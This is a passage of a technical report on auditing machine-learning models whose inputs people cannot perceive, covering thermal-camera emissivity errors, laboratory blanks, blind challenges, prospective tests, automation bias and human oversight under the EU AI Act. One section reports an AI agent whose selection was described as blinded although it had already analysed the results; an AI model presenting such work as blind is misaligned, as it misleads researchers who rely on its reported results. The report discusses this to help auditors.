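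Automated searches, such as the one by Shen and colleagues, can lengthen the list. On a benchmark of 57 known differences between sets of X-rays, that system's top answer was correct 47% of the time, and 23% of the time on the hardest ones. It also proposes only differences that a language model can put into words and that models trained on radiology reports can recognise, so it is unlikely to propose a slight shift in grey levels. Most hyperspectral images have no comparable collection of expert descriptions.

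An auditor who doesn't know what cue to look for can train a model on parts of the input that should not contain the answer. If the model can diagnose pneumonia from a strip of the X-ray that excludes the lungs, or identify a chemical from wavelengths it doesn't absorb, something in the data is leaking the label. This test works only if someone knows where the real signal can't be, and it misses cues that overlap with the real signal. In chest X-rays, cues to a patient's race were present in nearly every region and at every scale, including in the lungs.

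## Checking inputs and predictions with independent measurements

Ablation, attribution, probes and source-only baselines all start from the recorded signal, so they cannot show that the recording is wrong. Splitting the data by instrument or laboratory doesn't help either if every instrument has the same fault. A reviewer can often see that a photograph is blurred or overexposed, but a wrong temperature or a misread DNA letter looks like a correct one. To find the error, someone has to measure the same object again in another way.

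An auditor needs to check both the signal and the model's prediction, usually with different measurements. A thermometer can confirm the temperature that a thermal image shows for a bearing, but to check a model's prediction that the bearing will fail within a month, someone has to keep the machine running and record whether it does.

### A hot surface that looks cool

FLIR's *The measurement formula*, a manual page from a maker of thermal cameras, gives the total radiated power that a camera receives as

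W = ετWₒ + (1 − ε)τWᵣ + (1 − τ)Wₐ

Here ε is the object's emissivity and τ is the share of radiation that passes through the air. Wₒ, Wᵣ and Wₐ are the powers that perfect radiators would emit at the temperatures of the object, its surroundings and the air. The three terms are the object's own radiation, radiation from the surroundings that reflects off the object, and radiation from the air in between.

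At short range, τ is close to 1 and the air hardly matters. If the camera measures total radiated power, each remaining power equals σT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The equation becomes

W = σ[εTₒ⁴ + (1 − ε)Tᵣ⁴]

Suppose a piece of bare metal at 373 K (100 °C) has an emissivity of 0.10, and its surroundings are at 293 K (20 °C). The metal emits about 110 watts per square metre and reflects about 376, so more than three-quarters of the radiation that reaches the camera comes from the surroundings. If someone has set the camera's emissivity to 0.95, its software solves the same equation with the wrong value:

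T = [(W/σ − 0.05 × 293⁴) / 0.95]^¼ ≈ 305 K

The camera therefore shows 32 °C for a surface hot enough to boil water. Real cameras respond to only part of the infrared range, so the reading would differ a little.

The error isn't visible in the image, because a machine part that was actually at 32 °C would look the same. The user may not have chosen the emissivity setting. Klingspon, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) note in *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* that FLIR's application records a preset emissivity of 0.95 in every image file. That value is close to the emissivity of skin (0.98), weathered marble (0.96) and weathered metal (0.94), but far from that of polished metal (about 0.15). An image can therefore show accurate temperatures almost everywhere and a badly wrong one on a single shiny part.

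This error affects every later audit. An ablation test may correctly show that the model relies on the thermal image, and a faithful attribution may highlight the metal part. The model's answer that nothing is overheating is then a correct inference from a false input.

### Reference surfaces, blanks and repeat readings

Calibration compares an instrument's reading with a value known from another source. A thermal camera can be checked with a strip of tape whose emissivity is known and high. A technician sticks the tape to the metal, lets it warm up and measures both surfaces. If the tape reads about 373 K and the bare metal 305 K, the emissivity setting must be wrong for the metal, since both should be at the same temperature. The technician can then lower the setting until the metal's reading matches the tape's. FLIR's *Thermographic measurement techniques* warns that this method fails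 if the tape and the surface are at different temperatures.

The reference check also has to cover the temperatures at which people will use the camera. When an object is at the same temperature as its surroundings, the radiation it reflects makes up for the radiation it doesn't emit, so the reading is right at any emissivity setting. In the example, a camera set to 0.95 would correctly read 293 K from the metal on a cold machine, so it would pass a check before start-up and fail only once the machine was hot.

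Readings at several known temperatures can reveal the emissivity, ε. If the camera's emissivity setting is 1, a graph of the fourth power of the apparent temperature against the fourth power of the true temperature is a straight line with slope ε. But *Guidelines for developing optical clocks with 10⁻¹⁸ fractional frequency uncertainty* (2019) points out that the true surface temperature is hard to establish even with a sensor inside the sample, because air carries heat away, so the reference temperature also has some error.

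Even the right setting gives an uncertain temperature for shiny metal. If the technician entered an emissivity of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the camera would show 352 K, and at 0.05 it would show 421 K. A 5 K error in the assumed temperature of the surroundings would shift the reading by more than 20 K. Klingspon and colleagues show that such errors grow in proportion to 1/ε, so the correction is least reliable on low-emissivity surfaces, which need it most. *Component-wise Power Estimation of Electrical Devices Using Thermal Imaging* (2023) describes a workaround in which the researchers put a circuit board and the camera in a closed box to keep the reflected radiation constant, and estimated the temperature of the shiny wires from the temperatures next to them.

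Laboratories use blanks and known samples to check other kinds of signal. A blank contains everything except what they want to measure. If a DNA sequencing run on pure water returns DNA, something has contaminated the equipment. A known sample, such as a plastic film with well-documented infrared peaks, shows whether the instrument measures correctly when there is something to find.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants*, describe an experiment that used all of these checks. STK11 is a protein that helps suppress tumours, and researchers at the University of Vermont measured 28 altered versions, or variants, found in lung cancers. They put each variant into cells that glow more brightly when STK11 activates another tumour suppressor, p53. Cells that received no STK11 gene served as the blank, and the normal protein and a deliberately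 disabled one served as known samples. Chen and colleagues calculated each variant's activity as

activity = (variant − blank) / (normal − blank)

If the light readings were 300 for a variant, 100 for the blank and 500 for the normal protein, the variant's activity would be 0.5. If the blank were not subtracted, the activity would appear to be 0.6, which is high enough to meet the study's threshold for a working variant.

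The laboratory measured each variant in three to six separate experiments. One variant averaged 0.56, but the middle half of its readings ran from 0.36 to 0.79, so a single reading could easily have put it on the wrong side of the threshold. But repeating a measurement reveals only errors that vary between readings, so it would not expose the error in the hot metal's temperature, which would read about 305 K every time.

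### Second instruments and shared faults

A contact thermometer would reveal the error in the metal's temperature because its reading doesn't depend on emissivity. A second thermal camera with the same emissivity setting would make the same error.

If two instruments each miss 5% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases, or 25 in 10,000. If the same cause makes both miss faults, the joint rate can be as high as 5%, or 500 in 10,000, and at that limit the second instrument detects no faults that the first missed. The joint rate is 5% multiplied by the probability that the second instrument misses a fault that the first has missed. If that probability is one half, the joint rate is 2.5%, ten times the rate for independent misses. An auditor should therefore check what the instruments have in common, including default settings,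 calibration standards, sample preparation and operators.

People can also deliberately make a sensor record a false signal. The best defence is to compare its readings with those of a sensor that works on a different physical principle, and to reject any on which the two disagree.

Comparing several infrared bands can help separate reflected from emitted radiation, as in *Dual Band Thermal Videography* (2025). But bands recorded by one camera aren't fully independent, because heat from its optics and internal parts can affect them all.

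Klingspon and colleagues used a colour camera as the second instrument. Their software identifies the materials in a photograph, looks up their emissivities and corrects the temperature at each pixel. In simulated scenes that included shiny materials, this reduced the average error from 1.97 K to 0.91 K. However, the software was given the correct material for every pixel in that test, and errors of 0.10 in the emissivity table made the corrected temperatures less accurate than the uncorrected ones.

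On real images, the software mistook weathered wood for a metal pole and changed its estimated temperature by 23.6 K, about the correction that bare metal might have needed. At night, it could classify at most 8% of the image. The colour camera records different radiation, but the software identifies materials by how surfaces look, which isn't always a guide to what they are made of. None of the real datasets included contact-thermometer readings, so the method's accuracy outside the simulation is unknown.

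Two working instruments can also disagree because they measure different things. The Vermont researchers also tested whether each STK11 variant could attach phosphate to itself. The results agreed with the light test on 27 of the 28 variants. The exception, H202R, failed the light test but passed the phosphate test. Chen and colleagues think this variant binds p53 poorly but keeps its chemical activity. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe the same difficulty with models of gene regulation. A model trained on data from one laboratory method may seem to fail on data from another partly because the methods differ in noise, bias and range.

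### Blind challenges

In a blind challenge, organisers publish inputs but withhold the measured results until participants have submitted their predictions, so nobody can train a model on the answers or report only the examples that turned out well. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) has run such challenges for predictions about genetic variants since about 2010. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* (Jain, Bakolitsa et al., 2024) reviews the first five rounds, which had 50 challenges and 738 submissions. Independent assessors graded the predictions without knowing who had made them.

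In one challenge, participants predicted how well 163 rare variants of the enzyme NAGLU work. Activity below 15% of normal is strongly associated with Sanfilippo B disease. One of the leading methods predicted activity this low for 15 variants, and the laboratory confirmed 12 of them (80%). Choosing variants at random would have given about 25%, since 40 of the 163 were below the threshold. But the method missed 28 of those 40, so a prediction of higher activity did little to rule out low activity. Jain and colleagues picked this method as an example after the results were known, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

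A later CAGI challenge used the STK11 variants. Four teams submitted predictions in the summer of 2021, and the assessors compared them with those of five public tools. They excluded six variants that clinical databases had already classified, which left 10 faulty variants and 12 working ones. The best team's model, 3Cnet, had an AUC of 0.933. The public tool REVEL had 0.950, and PolyPhen-2, a much older one, had 0.883.

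With 10 faulty and 12 working variants, the AUC depends on only 120 pairs. REVEL ranked 114 of them correctly and 3Cnet 112. Chen and colleagues call this difference statistically significant because REVEL did better in 527 of 1,000 random resamples of the 22 variants. But drawing more resamples could make almost any small difference look significant without adding any new variants, so the results can't show which of the two is better.

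They also tested how well a single laboratory reading predicts the average of all readings and got an AUC of 0.964. They treat this as the upper limit for any model, although a perfect model could beat one noisy reading. REVEL therefore seems to be about as informative as one repeat of the experiment, at least for these variants.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for such experiments. Jain and colleagues found that the leading methods' predictions almost always matched each other better than the laboratory results. For NAGLU, the assessor identified 10 variants for which every method's prediction differed strongly from the experimental result. The models may share a fault, or the laboratory measurements may be wrong, and only further experiments can show which.

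Labels in clinical databases aren't fully independent, because guidelines allow experts to count computer predictions as evidence when they classify a variant. *Benchmarking AlphaMissense against ClinVar for Diagnostic Interpretation of Missense Variants* warns that comparing predictions with ClinVar, one such database, measures agreement with its labels, not absolute accuracy. Direct measurements can reveal errors that such a comparison might miss. In *Biochemical characterization of aspartylglucosaminidase missense variants of unclear significance*, the prediction tool AlphaMissense rated one variant likely benign, but the enzyme had only 20–30% of its normal activity, and the researchers classified the variant as disease-causing. In *Systematic functional evaluation of CNGA1 missense variants associated with retinitis pigmentosa*, however, the tool correctly classified 86.1% of the variants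 that laboratory tests had shown to be clearly normal or abnormal.

### Laboratory tests fixed in advance

In a prospective test, a model makes predictions about things nobody has measured, and a laboratory then measures them. Before the experiments start, the researchers should record the model version, the predictions they will test, the definition of a hit and the comparison group. Otherwise, they could relax the definition afterwards or report only the most successful batch.

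*Budget-Constrained Compound Library Prioritization with Risk Awareness and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends testing the model's choices alongside random or similarly diverse ones, and those from the laboratory's existing selection process if it has one. Comparing the model's choices with random ones shows whether the model is better than chance, and comparing them with those from the existing process shows whether it improves on current practice.

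In *MolRSI*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran two prospective tests of an AI agent that assembles prediction models into a screening or design procedure. In the first, the agent searched about 12.1 million compounds for antibiotics, and the laboratory tested 107 of them. A compound counted as a hit if it stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing at 32 micrograms per millilitre or less. In the second, the agent designed small proteins to bind to protein fragments that cells display on their surface. A design counted as a hit if it became more than 16 times as common after selection for binding to its target and favoured that target over similar ones.

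| Test | Hits chosen or designed with MolRSI | Hits in the comparison group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 17 of 107 (15.9%) | 21 of 241 (8.7%) | Experts' choices in an earlier study |
| Binding to a MART-1 fragment | 5 of 251 (2.0%) | 0 of 288 | Designs by another agent, Claude Science |
| Binding to a SARS-CoV-1 fragment | 3 of 266 (1.1%) | 0 of 267 | Designs by Claude Science |

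The antibiotic result is encouraging but uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 10 to 24% for MolRSI and 6 to 13% for the experts, overlap. Both studies used the same training data and compound library, but their laboratory work happened at different times, and the agent probably had newer prediction methods to choose from. A fairer test would have measured both sets of compounds in a single batch.

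The protein test compared the two agents under the same screening conditions. All eight hits came from MolRSI, which would have about a 0.3% chance of happening if the two agents' designs were equally good. A version of MolRSI without its learned ranking also had no hits among 479 designs, which suggests that the ranking mattered. Still, more than 98% of the MolRSI designs failed.

Recording the model version matters because similar versions can perform very differently. *SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 of 79 molecules designed by two variants of one system were potent antibiotics. One variant produced 11 of them and the other produced 2.

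Researchers also have to keep the results away from the model. In *El Agente Fármaco* (2026), an AI agent's prompt described its selection of 50 compounds as blinded, but the results were in the agent's database and it had already analysed them in the same conversation. Of the 50 compounds, 26 were hits (52.0%), compared with 298 of all 1,521 tested compounds (19.6%). The agent's query sorted the compounds by an existing rank and didn't use the results, but the agent chose that method after analysing them. The paper discloses this, but an auditor still shouldn't count the 52% as a blind prediction.

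### Untested predictions and unsound cues

Only 2.81% of the genomics papers in Zhou and colleagues' survey included laboratory confirmation, partly because cost limits how many predictions a laboratory can test. Automated experiments can test many more variants of a single gene. *Toward Advanced Quantitative Prediction of Missense Variant Effects* describes a CAGI challenge from December 2025 with 19,138 variants of the gene LPL. But Nagai and colleagues say experiments this dense on gene regulation remain feasible only at one or a few places in the genome.

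Laboratories usually spend their budget testing the most promising predictions. The 107 antibiotic candidates show how often MolRSI's top choices worked, but not how many useful compounds it rejected among the other 12 million. Finding out requires testing some low-scoring compounds too. *Phenotypic AI-based design of cell-specific small molecule cytotoxics* describes such a test, in which compounds with higher scores were generally more likely to harm the intended cancer cells. For one cell line, the model would have looked excellent if only high scorers had been tested, but low-scoring compounds also did much better than expected. The researchers found that very few compounds were active against those cells and lost confidence in that model.

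A correct prediction also doesn't show that the model used a valid cue. As with Blevins and Quigley's author probabilities, a high hit rate could come from recognising either a laboratory's style or the ring structure that makes its antibiotics effective.

An auditor can separate these explanations by choosing molecules for which they predict different scores. One group would contain the ring but look unlike the laboratory's work, and the other would resemble that work but lack the ring. The model's scores for the two groups show which cue it follows, and laboratory tests show which cue predicts activity. If the model scores the second group higher but only the first kills bacteria, its earlier hits came from a shortcut.

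## What human reviewers can and cannot check

An auditor needs time, records and equipment to compare laboratories, instruments or groups of molecules. Once a model is in use, the last check is often a person who gets one input and one answer and must accept or overrule the answer. If the input is a thermal image or a DNA sequence, this reviewer may have little basis for deciding. Training can sometimes help, because people can learn some cues that experts had always overlooked.

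### Teaching ophthalmologists a cue that a network found

Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists look at such photographs every day and can't do it. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used a network's explanations to look for differences between male and female retinas, and then taught those differences to people.

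Researchers trained a network to predict a person's sex from photographs of their eyes. They used 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes so that the network couldn't rely on illnesses that are more common in one sex. It reached an AUC of 0.658 on new photographs from a public collection and 0.728 on new photographs from a Vancouver hospital. A copy trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

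Heatmaps showed the network responding mainly to the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also had software alter photographs to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Pictures altered towards "male" gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. Delavari and colleagues used these results only to generate 14 hypotheses that software could test by measurement, such as that men's retinal vessels have more branches.

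Nine of the 14 hypotheses held on 100 photographs that the network had not been trained on. Five of those nine also held on another 400, after a correction for testing several hypotheses at once. In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and more nodes (the points that branches connect), and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

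The second test was worth doing because the differences shrank a lot. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values. For the number of branches, d fell from 1.07 on the first set to 0.27 on the second.

The researchers then showed 26 ophthalmologists and 31 non-experts 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female, and asked them to pick the male one. After a 15-minute lesson that described the differences and included 50 practice pairs with feedback, everyone repeated the test.

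| Group | Before the lesson | Practice with feedback | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.62% | 74.31% | 65.89% |
| Non-experts | 51.97% | 80.23% | 66.16% |

The ophthalmologists improved by about 14 percentage points. Dividing that gain by the typical spread between people, 5.4 points, gives an effect size of 2.63. The effect size is so large because nearly everyone started close to 50% and ended close to 66%. After training, the ophthalmologists still chose wrongly in a third of the pairs, and their experience gave them no advantage over the non-experts.

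### What the retinal study did not test

The percentage of pairs that people get right is comparable to an AUC, because both measure how often a male picture ranks above a female one. After the lesson, people did about as well as the network by this measure. Delavari and colleagues consider this consistent with people having learned everything the explanations drew from the network.

Similar scores don't show that people and the network use the same cues. The study established that the five traits differ between men and women, but it didn't establish that the network uses them. To test that, the researchers could have darkened the area around the optic disc in a photograph and checked whether the network's answer moved towards "male".

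People may have used more than the five traits. If a trait follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, choosing the picture with the higher value is right with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For the number of nodes, d was 0.30 on the second set of photographs, which gives 58%. If all five traits were independent, their combined d would be the square root of the sum of their squared d values, about 0.55, which gives 65%. Independence is a generous assumption, because three of the traits describe the same network of vessels.

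People judging by eye therefore did at least as well as software would with exact measurements of all five traits. The test pairs may have shown the differences more clearly than the 400 photographs did, or people may have learned something else from the feedback. A group that practised without being told about the traits would have helped distinguish these explanations.

The participants never saw the network's answers either, so the study doesn't show whether trained reviewers could catch its errors. Suppose a network is right on 73% of pairs, a reviewer is right on 66%, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 pairs, the reviewer would disagree with about 178 of the network's 270 wrong answers and about 248 of its 730 right ones, so most of the objections would be mistaken. If the network were right on 97% of pairs, only about 20 of the reviewer's 350 objections would be correct. A reviewer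 who had learned the same cue as the network would tend to make the same errors and so catch fewer of them.

The 97% figure is realistic. Delavari and colleagues cite a network trained on about 1.8 million retinal photographs that reached an AUC of 0.97. The retina must therefore contain much more information about sex than people have learned to use. Ipek Oruç, who led the study, told the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute that researchers have yet to discover additional differences.

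Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) had less success teaching the same task in an earlier study, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. Their online quiz taught people to use features such as the angle between certain blood vessels. After 50 practice pictures with feedback, the 210 participants averaged 54% on 50 test pictures, compared with 82.9% for the researchers' network. Judging single pictures is harder than comparing pairs, but this explains only part of the gap between the two studies, since someone who gets 66% of pairs right should get about 61% of single pictures right.

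Dieck and colleagues tested one hypothesis on the network itself. They suspected that it used a pattern in women's light-sensitive cells, which arises because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so lack this pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female. It could therefore recognise a female eye without the pattern.

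Both lessons used ordinary colour photographs, in which a teacher can point to the cue. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example. Researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which plays better than any person, and taught them to grandmasters, who could also see the whole board.

People can learn to recognise a cue in a spectrum only if the rendering shows it. In the four-band example, practice with the false-colour picture would not help anyone tell the two spectra apart, but people could probably learn to do it in minutes if the software displayed b4 − b3 as brightness.

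### Tools for explaining multimodal models

A reviewer who can't learn the cue might still follow what the model does with the input. In *MULTIVIZ*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) built a set of displays for this purpose and tested them on people. The displays show which parts of each channel matter, which parts of different channels the model combines, what activates its internal features, and how those features add up to an answer.

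In the first study, 15 people tried to predict a model's answers from the displays. The researchers divided them into groups of three, each with a different selection of displays.

| Task | Channels | Accuracy with only the important parts of each channel | Accuracy with all displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about pictures | Text, images | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Naming a film's genre | Text, images | 50.0% | 65.0% |
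| Judging sentiment | Text, video, audio | 71.7% | 100% |

More displays generally helped, but with only three people in each group, the figures are imprecise. Every group had some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done with the inputs alone. People who can predict a model's answer also may still not know whether it is right. The paper cites earlier research in which explanations of a model that answers questions about pictures didn't help people predict its answers or failures.

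The other studies measured confidence and agreement because there were no correct answers to compare with. Three people sorted a model's errors by whether it had misread one channel, combined the channels wrongly or failed in the final step. On questions about photographs, the displays raised their agreement from 0.24 to 0.79 on a standard score where 1 is perfect agreement, and their average confidence from 2.15 to 3.85 out of 5. But people can agree confidently on a wrong explanation, especially if they are all looking at the same display.

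The most convincing result is that the displays helped find a bug. Users noticed that two internal features of one model were linked to questions about colour. The model was right on only 5.5% of the questions where "blue" was either the correct answer or the model's answer. Liang and colleagues traced this to widely used software that swapped the red and blue values of each picture before the model received it.

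Here the tool led to a specific fault that others could confirm in the code. But the users knew what blue looks like, so "orange" was obviously the wrong answer for blue plastic bins. If software swapped two bands of a hyperspectral image, no reviewer would find the result odd. A known sample would expose the error, but only if someone ran it through the same software.

The user studies covered text, images, video and audio, all of which people can perceive. The toolkit also accepts time series and tables from hospital records, which are closer to the abstract inputs this report is about, but the main studies didn't test whether the toolkit helps people with those.

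### How advice and explanations mislead experts

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of this bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

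The effect can be large even when experts can read the input. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

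These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them and knew how to interpret it. Experience protected them to some extent, presumably because they could form their own opinion. Someone reviewing a prediction made from 200 infrared bands has no independent opinion to compare with it. The same 2026 paper cites research in which automation bias increased when the output was harder to check, which suggests that inputs people can't perceive are among the worst cases.

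Explanations don't reliably solve this problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it came with explanations, which didn't help them recognise the bias. That figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm.

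Other results are more favourable, and the form of the explanation seems to matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises several earlier studies. In one, radiologists who saw which features of the image at hand had influenced the AI were more accurate than those who saw typical examples of each category. They also became more willing to accept its advice, largely without noticing that they had been influenced. In another study, explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experienced ones.

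People also may not know how much they rely on a system. The same summary mentions clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it. Asking reviewers whether they trust a model is therefore a poor way to measure over-reliance. A better test is to insert wrong answers, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewers accept.

One remedy is an interface that makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own answer first. The 2025 summary reports that without such measures, users often deferred to wrong suggestions. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing confidence levels, giving explanations that people have to evaluate, and requiring doctors to document that they have confirmed a recommendation. It also warns that people who defer for long enough may lose the skill to check the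 system.

Most of these measures assume that the reviewer can judge the input. A radiologist can commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, but a reviewer who has to guess a binding site from a string of DNA letters gains nothing by guessing first. To form an opinion, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as a second measurement or the patient's symptoms.

Orgad and colleagues point out that an explanation may describe a model correctly and still not help the person who receives it. They suggest judging explanations by whether people make better decisions with them. For a spectrum, that would mean comparing the decisions of reviewers who receive the highlighted bands with those of reviewers who receive only the model's answer, on cases where a laboratory has established the correct answer.

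### Whether tested performance is enough

If explanations help people so unreliably, an organisation might skip them and rely on evidence that the model is usually right. Researchers disagree about whether this is acceptable. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question in medicine and found no consensus and no trend over time.

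The philosopher Alex John London, the best-known defender of judging models by tested performance, argues that medicine often doesn't know why a treatment works, and that careful trials are frequently more reliable than theories about causes. Doctors prescribed lithium and paracetamol long before anyone could fully explain how they worked. On this view, it harms patients to choose a less accurate model because people can understand it.

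The philosopher Luciano Floridi wants to make explainability a principle of medical ethics, alongside justice, respect for patients' autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. His supporters say that doctors have to justify their decisions to patients, and can't do so without knowing what those decisions were based on. Some also argue that a doctor whose diagnosis contradicts an unexplained one has no rational way to settle the disagreement.

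Several of the reviewed papers point out a weakness in the comparison with drugs. A drug that works in a trial will usually work in the next hospital, but a model may not. One model for detecting eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the pictures taken in a poorly lit Thai hospital.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that this is a fault in the model and its data, and that people can find it by examining how the developers built and tested the model. A doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data without needing an explanation of the individual prediction. An explanation also doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere.

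Explanations can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. In a well-known example, a model learned to predict lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma, because hospitals had given these patients intensive care so quickly that they did well. A doctor who saw "asthma" listed as a reason for low risk would immediately object, but the model would have scored well on records from the same hospitals. London answers that the model correctly predicted risk under normal care and would have needed data on treatments to predict anything else. Even so, someone had to notice that people might use it to decide who gets intensive care.

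The objection depended on the doctor understanding the word "asthma". If the explanation had listed a peak at 1,003 units in a spectrum, hardly anyone would have objected. Blackman and Veerapen similarly argue that if a doctor has no other information to judge the explanation of a treatment recommendation by, the explanation makes no difference and the doctor is relying on test results anyway.

They also argue mathematically that the best explainable model can't be better than the best model overall, because explainable models are a subset of all models. This is true, but no developer has the best possible model of either kind. With limited data, a simpler model may work better in a new hospital because it has learned fewer accidental patterns, as supporters of explainable models claim. Developers therefore can't use the argument to choose between two actual models.

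Reviewers can do little with an explanation when they can't perceive the input, so the case for relying on tested performance is stronger for these inputs than for photographs. But the tests have to be much stricter than an overall AUC, which can be high even when the model barely works within any one laboratory. Explanations still help the specialists who design these tests, because a suspicious band or atom gives them something to vary in the next experiment.

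Blackman and Veerapen find the case against unexplained models persuasive when a system acts alone, but much less so when a person makes the decision and the model is one source of information among several. When a reviewer can't perceive the input and has no other information, the reviewer nominally makes the decision, but in practice the system is close to acting alone.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

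*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's page, will require that people be able to effectively oversee systems the Act classifies as high-risk while they are in use. Developers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisations that use it, or both. The measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

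- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the tools available;
- decide not to use the system, or overrule its output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, and under the amended *Article 113*, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these include systems for employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, which had faced a deadline of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). It also says the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish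 standards on how developers can comply.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to perceive the input. Under a narrow interpretation, a technician who can't see infrared could meet the requirements by knowing that the camera misreads shiny metal, understanding the alarm and having the authority to ignore it. Under a more demanding interpretation, oversight is effective only if the technician can tell when a particular temperature reading is wrong. The developer would then have to provide a way to check, such as a contact thermometer or a strip of reference tape.

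The demanding reading better fits the aim of preventing harm, but the list itself mostly covers knowledge and authority. Anyone can press a stop button or reject an answer, but without independent information the rejection is a guess, and in the retinal example most such guesses would have been wrong. The duty to remain aware of automation bias also offers little protection, since clinicians who described themselves as sceptical still followed the advice. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, researcher Johannes Walter warns that too many people regard human oversight as a cure-all.

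Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. If such a system matched faces in thermal images, both people would probably look at the same false-coloured picture, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than two independent checks. Ideally, one of them would work from a different source, such as a daylight photograph or an identity document.

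### What is left for the reviewer

How much a reviewer can contribute depends on why the input is inaccessible. The table gives an example for each of the four reasons. The last column lists what the reviewer has to accept from other people, who may not have checked it.

| Reason | What the reviewer can judge directly | What requires a tool | What the reviewer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal is outside the range of a sense (thermal image) | What the object is, whether it is shiny, whether the camera points at it | Which areas look warmer, from a rendering; the actual temperature, from a thermometer | The camera's calibration and settings, if nobody takes a second reading |
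| People have no sense for it (DNA) | Whether the sample's label is right and the prediction fits the patient's symptoms | Whether the sequence contains a known site, from a database search | The sequencing, the database labels and any machine-written descriptions of features |
| It has too many dimensions (hyperspectral image) | What the scene looks like in ordinary light | A few bands at a time, or the full spectrum of one spot | That the bands left out of the picture didn't decide the answer |
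| The cue is too subtle (X-ray) | The image quality, the patient's position and visible signs of disease | Whether a classifier can detect the suspected cue, and whether error rates differ between groups | That the answer doesn't depend on a cue nobody has thought of |

Most of what a reviewer can judge directly lies outside the signal. An inspector who knows that a machine part is polished steel has good reason to doubt a low temperature reading. A doctor who knows the patient may doubt a genetic prediction without being able to read the sequence. Organisations lose this check if the reviewer works away from the machine or the patient and receives only the model's answer and a rendering.

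Tools reduce what a reviewer has to take on trust, but the reviewer also has to trust the tools. A database search lets a biologist check a highlighted stretch of DNA, provided the database is right. The descriptions that GPT-5 agents wrote for a protein model's features are easy to read, but a reviewer who relies on them is trusting GPT-5 to explain the protein model. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI system doesn't remove the problem. In the 2026 paper on falsified findings, AI agents that read medical images were also swayed differently depending on who had supposedly supplied the false finding.

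A hospital can look for signs that diagnoses depend on race only by comparing the model's errors across many patients whose race is recorded. Reviewers are unlikely to detect the subtle cues in X-rays by examining each case more closely.
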